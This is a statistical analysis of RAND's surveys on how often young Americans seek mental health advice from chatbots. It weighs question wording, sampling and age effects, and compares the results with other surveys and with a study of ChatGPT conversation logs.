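In both surveys, about 3.5 million young people asked chatbots for mental health advice at least monthly. The number who asked less often rose from 1.9 million to 4.7 million. On these estimates, all of the growth was among occasional users, including people who had tried it once and stopped.

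In its press release, RAND says that chatbots "are becoming an increasingly common source of emotional and mental health support". More young people had tried them by November, but the surveys provide no evidence that more were relying on them regularly.

However, the early figures come from only 112 users. In the chart by McBain and colleagues, 10 of them sought advice daily or almost daily, 28 weekly, 41 monthly and 30 "hardly ever". The other three chose "never", although they had just said that they had sought advice.

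Those three answers must involve a mistake. The respondents may have clicked the wrong option, or they may have stopped asking chatbots for advice and thought the frequency question was about the present. Removing them would lower the 13.1% by about 0.2 points if they were all under 18 and by about 0.75 points if they were all older, because young adults had such large weights. The share of users asking at least monthly would rise from 65.5% to between 67% and 70%, which would make the later fall slightly larger. Any similar mistakes in the November survey would offset some of this.

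Even with so few users, chance is unlikely to explain the whole change in frequency. With a design effect of 2 in both surveys, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the monthly share is about 7 to 39 percentage points. The interval for the growth in occasional use, about 3 to 10 points, also excludes zero.

The finding that regular use stayed flat is much less certain. The interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly 4 percentage points to a rise of 3, as a share of all young people. Regular use could therefore have grown by about a third, from 8.6% to 11.6%, without these surveys detecting it.

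Part of the shift would likely have appeared even if RAND had repeated the same questionnaire, because the number of people who have "ever" done something accumulates. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, 13 have asked a chatbot for advice, and 9 of them do so every month. Over the next few months, 6 more try it. Two of those 6 start asking every month, while 3 of the original 9 stop. Now 19 have tried it and 8 ask every month, which is 42% of users. These figures almost exactly match the November results, with real growth in the number who had tried it and no growth in regular use.

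The wording changes could produce much the same pattern. A person who says yes only because the list now includes "stressed", or because the mention of Character.AI reminded her, is more likely to have asked once or twice than every week. The same is true of former users who said yes because of the word "ever". The frequency results are therefore consistent with real growth in casual use, a broader question, or both.

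The answer options could also have contributed. The top three look the same in both surveys, but the earlier one had no option between monthly and "hardly ever". If RAND added one in November, such as "a few times a year", someone who asked every six or seven weeks could have chosen it instead of rounding up to monthly.

Users rated the advice about the same in both surveys, with 92.7% calling it somewhat or very helpful in the early survey and 91.7% in November. Because nearly everyone chose one of the two favorable answers, these percentages would hardly change even if a different question brought in a few less enthusiastic users.

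### What the ages can tell

The estimated rise among under-18s, from about 8% to about 16%, can't be checked against a published figure because press reports on the November survey, including EMARKETER's *1 in 5 youths now use AI for mental health support*, give a rate for ages 18 to 21 but not for adolescents. The estimate assumes that young adults made up 37% of the population, but changing that share has little effect. The November rate for under-18s would be 16.7% if the share were 34% and 15.9% if it were 40%.

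The early survey had 911 respondents under 18, and the November one probably had around 700. With a design effect of 2, the increase of about 8.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 13 points. The evidence against chance is stronger for adolescents than for the whole sample, because the comparison leaves out the heavily weighted young adults. The doubling among adolescents is therefore probably due to a real change or a difference between the surveys rather than chance.

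A broader question should have raised the figure for young adults too, since college students also experience stress. If the new wording had raised the number of yes answers by a fifth at every age, the rate at 18 to 21 would have gone from 22.2% to about 27% with no change in behavior. The actual figure was 24%, which is only weak evidence against a large wording effect because the measured change in this age group could be off by about 10 points in either direction.

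Adolescents might also be more sensitive to the changes, since they are less likely than a 20-year-old to know the term "generative AI".

### Evidence that more young people were using AI

RAND has its own evidence of rapid change during the same months. The share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to the RAND press release in eSchool News. Both figures come from the American Youth Panel, so a switch from Ipsos to RAND can't explain the increase. The share using Google Gemini more than doubled, to 28%.

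Use of AI for homework rose mostly among younger students and stayed fairly steady in college, which resembles the age pattern for mental health advice. Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, reports that homework use rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school. K-12 Dive gives 63% instead of 60% for high school, and it isn't clear which is right.

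A teenager already using ChatGPT for an essay can ask it about a fight with his father without needing a new app or account. If the share asking for advice had grown in proportion to homework use, it would have risen from 13.1% to about 16.9%, which would account for 3.8 points of the 6.1-point increase.

Growth in homework use matches the rise in advice seeking less well within the adolescent group. Middle schoolers had the larger increase in homework use, but the estimated rise in advice seeking was mostly at ages 15 to 17, from about 11% to between 20% and 24%. If advice seeking in that group had grown in proportion to high school homework use, it would have reached only about 14%. Either older teenagers who already used AI began asking it about their feelings, or something else raised their November figure.

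The spread of AI use for homework could have raised the November estimate, because the question newly mentioned stress and some students may have counted homework help as advice. If 3% of the students who used AI for homework counted it this way, they would add nearly 2 percentage points to the estimate.

Other surveys found slower growth. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) describes AI use among Americans aged 14 to 29 as "largely stable" over the past year. About 51% used it at least weekly and 19% never did. Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* (2025) found 47% using it weekly and 79% using it at all. Most people in this age range are adults, so the results are compatible with RAND's finding that college use was steady while school use grew. They could also mean that RAND's youth panel, which was adding members during 2025, overstated national growth.

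Working-age adults took up AI during this period. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimates that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up 10 points in 12 months. That is a relative increase of about 22%, less than half the 47% increase in the RAND surveys. The difference isn't a reason to dismiss the larger figure, because a new use of AI can grow faster than AI use overall, especially from a low starting point.

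The true share of young people who had ever asked a chatbot for advice very likely rose, since chatbot use was growing in schools and the number of people who have ever tried something tends to increase. But most of the known wording changes also push the November figure upward. If the question had stayed the same, a rise of 3 to 5 points seems more likely than the full 6.1. That range is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it excludes any effect of changing panels.

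### How to isolate the effect of the wording

RAND could use a split-sample test to estimate how much of the published rise came from the change in question wording. It would take one group of young people from one panel and randomly give half of them the early 2025 question and the other half the November one. The two halves should have the same habits on average, so if 16% of the first half and 19% of the second said yes, the best estimate of the wording effect would be 3 points. RAND could then subtract that from the published rise.

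The test could also measure the effect of each change separately. Two names for the technology, two lists of examples and two lists of feelings make eight possible versions of the question, and each respondent would get one at random. Across the eight versions, half of all respondents would see "stressed" and half would not, so every comparison would still use the full sample. This works well as long as the effect of one change doesn't depend strongly on the others.

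RAND would need about 2,500 respondents in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, but the whole American Youth Panel has roughly 2,000 members. If 58% of them answered, each half would have fewer than 600 respondents. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 6 points, which is the size of the entire rise.

RAND could get around this with a larger sample of volunteers. Volunteers are a poor basis for estimating how many young people use chatbots, but randomly assigning them to the two wordings would make the comparison fair even if the sample is unrepresentative. The wording could still affect volunteers differently from other teenagers.

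Follow-up questions would be even cheaper. RAND could ask everyone the early question, then ask those who said no whether they had sought help when stressed, and finally whether they had used Character.AI or Meta AI in this way. Each follow-up would show how many people that change adds. These counts would probably be too high, because some respondents who are asked three times will start to think the researcher wants a yes, but they would still be useful as upper limits.

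The simplest way to make future surveys comparable is to keep one version of the questions fixed. Jonathan Cantor told Dolan (2025), in *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, that researchers should continue to include "similar survey questions" to track trends. RAND has good reason to update its examples as new chatbots appear, but it could give the old version to a random part of each new sample. This would allow a direct comparison with the previous survey and, after a few rounds, provide enough respondents to measure how the changes in wording affect answers.

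## How other surveys and chat records compare

In other surveys, the share of young people who said they turn to chatbots for support ranged from nearly 3% to 72%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since a student might say she doesn't use a chatbot for "mental health support" but agree that she uses one when stressed. Age explains some of the rest, and the way researchers recruited respondents probably does too.

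Pew Research Center's survey is the closest to RAND's in date and method. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers between September 25 and October 9, 2025, a few weeks before RAND's November survey.

Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard published a much higher figure for young adults in November 2026. They found that 34.1% of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 had at some point used generative AI for help with psychological problems, and 27% had done so in the month before the survey, according to the Ukrainian news report *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (24 Канал, 2026).

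NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers two more surveys. The JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, as well as for schoolwork. Common Sense Media, an online safety group, measured any use of chatbots or AI companions and found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and nearly three-quarters of 13-year-olds had used one.

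Common Sense Media had earlier reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". McBain, Zhang and colleagues cite that figure in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026) as an example of how widely estimates vary.

The lowest figure comes from England, where nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed had used chatbots for mental health support, according to *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026). That survey is almost certainly Okechukwu and colleagues' study of 24,000 students, 662 of whom (2.8%) had done so in the past year.

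| Survey | Who answered | Date | What counted | Time window | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, from RAND's panel | November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% |
| Pew | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, from Ipsos's panel | September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice | Ever | 12% |
| Rutgers and Harvard | 1,500 Americans aged 18–24 | Published November 2026 | Help with psychological problems | Ever | 34.1% |
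| | | | | Past month | 27% |
| JED Foundation | 5,500 US students aged 9–17 | Reported October 2026 | Companionship, or use when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Not clear | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media | Teenagers | Reported by September 2025 | Use as "companions" | Ever | 72% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,000 students in England | Reported 2026 | Mental health support | Past year | Nearly 3% |

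### How much the question matters

Two teenagers NPR interviewed show how survey answers can depend on the wording of the question. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many. She would count in the JED survey, which included feeling overwhelmed, and probably in RAND's, which included stress. But she might well tell Pew that she had never gotten emotional support from a chatbot. A 15-year-old in Texas was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would probably say yes to all three surveys, although he might not if asked whether he had used a chatbot for "mental health support."

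The term "companion" can be even broader. Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions, while 64% told Pew later in 2025 that they used chatbots at all. Common Sense Media must have counted things that Pew's respondents didn't think of as chatbots, or reached teenagers who used them more.

Pew's other results help show how much a broader question could add. McClain and colleagues found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation. Some of them were surely among the 12% who had sought emotional support or advice, so the two groups together made up between 16% and 28% of teenagers. Even 28% is far below the Common Sense Media and JED figures. Getting close to those figures with Pew's data would require adding the 47% who had used chatbots for fun or entertainment. Including entertainment might be reasonable in a study of companionship, since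 joking with an invented character is a kind of company, but it has little to do with mental health advice.

The two-thirds figure in the JED survey is also hard to interpret because it combines companionship with several kinds of distress. A 10-year-old who chats with a bot because he is bored could count the same as a 17-year-old who turns to one during a panic attack. It is unclear from NPR's wording whether the figure is a share of all students or only of the 90% who had used a chatbot. If only of chatbot users, it would be about 60% of all students.

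The time window matters less than the wording in most of these surveys, because nearly all of them asked about any past use. The English survey, however, covered only the past year. Limiting RAND's question to the past year would probably not bring its 19.2% close to the English survey's 3%, since 8.2% of all RAND respondents said they asked for advice at least monthly. The rest of the gap could come from the phrase "mental health support", the students' ages, or real differences between the two countries.

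### What age can explain

Common Sense Media's results suggest that many children first try a chatbot at around 12 or 13. A survey that starts at age 9 should therefore find a smaller share using chatbots for advice than one that starts at 13, if the question is the same. The JED survey started at 9, yet its figure is far higher than Pew's, so age can't explain the difference.

RAND's figure should also be higher than Pew's because RAND included people up to age 21. Excluding the young adults lowers RAND's figure from 19.2% to about 16%, by the rough calculation in the earlier sections. This removes nearly half the gap with Pew.

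The Rutgers and Harvard survey included people aged 22 to 24, who were too old for RAND's. Among 18- to 21-year-olds in RAND's November survey, 24.1% had asked a chatbot for advice. Suppose the same was true of that age group in the Rutgers and Harvard survey, and that each year of age had an equal number of respondents. The rate among those aged 22 to 24 would have to be x in this equation:

(4 × 24.1% + 3 × x) ÷ 7 = 34.1%

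To explain the whole 10-point difference, about 47% of the older respondents would need to have asked a chatbot for help. It's hard to see why 23-year-olds would be twice as likely as 20-year-olds to have asked, so the older respondents probably explain only a small part of the difference.

Nor does the wording help much. "Help with psychological problems" sounds narrower than advice when sad or stressed, and a narrower question should have produced a lower figure. (24 Канал's description is a Ukrainian paraphrase, so the English question may have been broader than it sounds.)

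The time between the surveys could explain more of the difference. In RAND's surveys, the share of all young people using chatbots for mental health advice rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month between early 2025 and November. If use among young adults had risen at that pace after November, it would have gone from 24.1% to about 30% by July 2026. But RAND's estimate for young adults rose by only 1.9 points over eight and a half months in 2025.

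24 Канал presents the 34.1% as growth from 22.2% in 2024 and 24.1% in 2025. Those earlier percentages are identical to RAND's for ages 18 to 21, though RAND's 22.2% comes from February and March 2025, not 2024. If they are RAND's, the apparent trend combines surveys by two teams with different questions and age ranges, so it isn't good evidence that use among young adults rose by 10 points in a year.

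### Whom the researchers reached

Sampling could explain much of the remaining difference between RAND's young adults and those in the Rutgers and Harvard survey. 24 Канал doesn't mention how the researchers recruited their 1,500 respondents. The 34.1% may well be too high if they used volunteers from an online panel. If they recruited by address, as RAND did, the 34.1% would be a much stronger reason to think that RAND's figure for young adults was too low or soon went out of date.

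The two samples seem to differ in how often users sought help as well as in the number of users. In the Rutgers and Harvard survey, 79% of those who had ever sought help from AI had done so in the past month (27 ÷ 34.1). In RAND's November survey, only 42.8% of users said they asked at least monthly. The questions aren't equivalent, since someone who asks a few times a year may have asked in the past month. But even if a third of RAND's less frequent users had done so, the share of users who had asked in the past month would be only about 62%. Either young adults were using chatbots much more regularly by the time of the later survey, or the researchers had reached a group of unusually frequent users.

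Chance is a weaker explanation for the 10-point difference. With about 250 young adults in RAND's sample and a design effect of 2 in both surveys, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 18 points.

Gaps of this size are common in research on the subject. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* compares two US samples of about 1,800 adults, in which 24% and 35% had used large language models (the technology behind chatbots) for mental health. Sampling error alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. Among people with a past or present mental health condition, 49% of a US sample and 38% of a Dutch one had done so.

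Estimates for students vary even more. In early 2024, 5% of 428 US students had sought mental health support from a chatbot, compared with 40% of the first-year applied psychology students in the researchers' own sample. Some of that increase may be real, because chatbots became much more popular in between. But people who choose to study psychology are presumably more interested than most in their own mental health, so they shouldn't be treated as typical 18-year-olds.

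The JED survey may also have a sampling problem, because 90% of its students, aged 9 to 17, had used a chatbot. Common Sense Media found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one. Even if every teenager aged 13 to 17 had too, the overall figure would be only about 77%, assuming equal numbers at each age. To reach 90%, no more than about a fifth of the students could have been under 13. So either the JED sample was older than its age range suggests, its students used chatbots more than Common Sense Media's, or the two organizations defined a chatbot differently. Any of these would also raise the share of students who used one when stressed or lonely.

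### What surveys with questions about symptoms add

Unlike RAND, the Rutgers and Harvard researchers and the JED Foundation asked about mental health symptoms. In the Rutgers and Harvard survey, young adults who had recently used a chatbot for psychological support had 2.29 times the adjusted odds of reporting clinically significant symptoms of depression and 1.88 times the adjusted odds for anxiety. In the JED survey, young people who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

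These results make it more likely that greater need explains part of the link RAND found between chatbot use and speaking with a physician, but they don't show that chatbots made anyone worse. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the JED Foundation, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI harms students or distressed students seek it out. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who wasn't involved in either survey, thinks both may be happening.

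Chatbot users in the Rutgers and Harvard survey were also more likely to turn to friends and family for support. 24 Канал reports the differences as 50% and 63%, but these are probably odds ratios of 1.50 and 1.63. The researchers found no statistically significant link between chatbot use and seeking professional help. RAND's result was about talking to a physician about mental health, which is a different measure, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

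The users' reasons included being able to use a chatbot at any time (58.4%), feeling less judged than by people (49.6%), and the lower cost compared with therapy (35.9%). Feeling judged by people could help explain why most of RAND's users told nobody, although the two surveys questioned different people.

### What ChatGPT conversations show

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Chat records avoid both problems, and five members of the RAND team used them in a study published in JAMA Network Open in August 2026. McBain and colleagues analyzed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

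They used a large language model to classify the conversations. It gave each one a score of 0, 1 or 2 on four scales: how central mental health was to the conversation, how far the user was seeking help, how much clinical language there was, and how severe the distress was. The researchers then counted mental health conversations in two ways:

| Definition | What it required | Conversations | Share |
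|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | An identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem | 1,317 | 0.21% |
| Expansive | At least a limited or peripheral presence of mental health as a topic | 30,394 | 4.90% |

The second figure is 23 times the first, although both come from the same conversations. A student who asks ChatGPT to write a short story about a depressed detective could count under the expansive definition but not under the conservative one. McBain and colleagues argue that such differences in definition help explain why public estimates range from the 72% for "companions" to OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages in a week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania.

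To check the classifier, two of the researchers read 370 randomly selected conversations and decided whether each was related to mental health. They agreed on 94%, and a third researcher decided the other 22. The classifier flagged 87% of the conversations that the researchers considered related to mental health, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Because unrelated conversations are much more common, a third of the conversations it flagged were mistakes.

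Those accuracy figures cast doubt on the expansive estimate. They imply that the human labelers marked about 39 of the 370 conversations (10%) as related to mental health, about twice the 4.90% found in the whole dataset, which is odd for a random sample. The labelers may have applied a looser standard than the expansive definition, or the sample may have come from a different mix of conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated conversations throughout the dataset, those errors alone would account for the entire 4.90%. The published confidence interval of 4.84% to 4.95% doesn't account for such errors.

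The abstract describes this as a study of adolescents, but the methods don't mention users' ages, so the results are better read as describing ChatGPT users of all ages in this collection. The collection also leaves out Character.AI, My AI and every other service that people may prefer for personal conversations. Users may have withheld their most private problems if they knew that others might read what they typed.

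Conversation records also can't show feelings that users don't put into words. If a girl close to tears over her homework types only "explain moles to me", her record looks the same as a calm classmate's. RAND's question could capture her feelings because she could report them herself.

### Why 0.21% of conversations doesn't contradict 19.2% of people

A share of conversations and a share of people have different denominators. Suppose 100 teenagers each have 200 conversations with a chatbot. If 19 of them ask for mental health advice in one conversation each, then 19% of the teenagers have asked for it, but only about 0.1% of the conversations (19 of 20,000) are about mental health. If instead only 5 teenagers ask for such advice, but do so in every conversation, the share of teenagers falls to 5% and the share of conversations rises to 5% (1,000 of 20,000).

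If users and nonusers have the same number of conversations on average, the relationship is:

share of conversations = share of people × share of those people's conversations that are about mental health

If 19.2% of people are users, the conservative figure of 0.21% would mean about 1 in 90 of their conversations was a request for this kind of help. The expansive figure of 4.90% would mean about 1 in 4. The first is easy to believe for teenagers who mostly use ChatGPT for homework, and the second seems high, but neither can confirm or refute the survey's estimate. To compare the survey with the chat records directly, researchers would need to group conversations by person and count the people with at least one about mental health. They would also need each person's age and use of other chatbots.

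McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report three categories separately: crises, requests framed in clinical terms, and broader conversations about feelings or relationships. RAND's survey question covers all three, and most of its yes answers probably fall into the last. If surveys used these categories, their results would still be shares of people, but readers could tell whether two studies counted the same kind of use.

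### What Pew's 12% implies for RAND's under-18s

Pew surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds, so a comparison has to leave out RAND's 12-year-olds. Based on the rough rates estimated earlier for ages 12 to 14 and 15 to 17, about 17% of 13- to 17-year-olds in RAND's November survey had asked a chatbot for advice. Pew's figure is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14%. If RAND had about 600 respondents of these ages and a design effect of 2, the interval for the difference of 5 percentage points is roughly 0 to 10 points, so chance could explain the difference, but only just.

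Wording is a better explanation. The gap would disappear if three in ten of the teenagers who said yes in RAND's survey would not have called what they got "emotional support or advice". Pew also reported emotional support alongside other uses, such as searching for information and getting help with schoolwork. If teenagers saw these options together, one who had asked for help with a stressful assignment could have ticked only "schoolwork".

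Parents may also have affected the answers teenagers gave Pew, which recruited them through their parents and surveyed the parents too. Teenagers who know that a parent is answering questions about their chatbot use may be less willing to admit that they confide in one. RAND also needs parents' permission, but it can contact many of its young members directly afterward.

Differences between the survey panels may also explain the gap. All of Pew's teenagers came through Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which RAND used in early 2025 but not in November. In RAND's early survey, about 9% of 13- to 17-year-olds had asked a chatbot for advice. The two surveys that used Ipsos's panel thus have the two lower figures, possibly because its members were less likely than RAND's to use chatbots this way, or to say so. But growth in use during 2025 could also explain the pattern, so it is only weak evidence that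 the panels differ.

Given Pew's result, RAND's estimate of about 16% for under-18s is more likely to be too high than too low. If the rate were 12% for ages 13 to 17 and about 5% for 12-year-olds, it would be about 11% for all under-18s. Combined with RAND's 24.1% for young adults, the rate for ages 12 to 21 would be about 16% instead of 19.2%, and the rise since early 2025 would be less than 3 percentage points. But Pew's question was narrower than RAND's, so 11% is probably too low for what RAND was measuring, and the true rate among under-18s is more likely between 11% and 16%.
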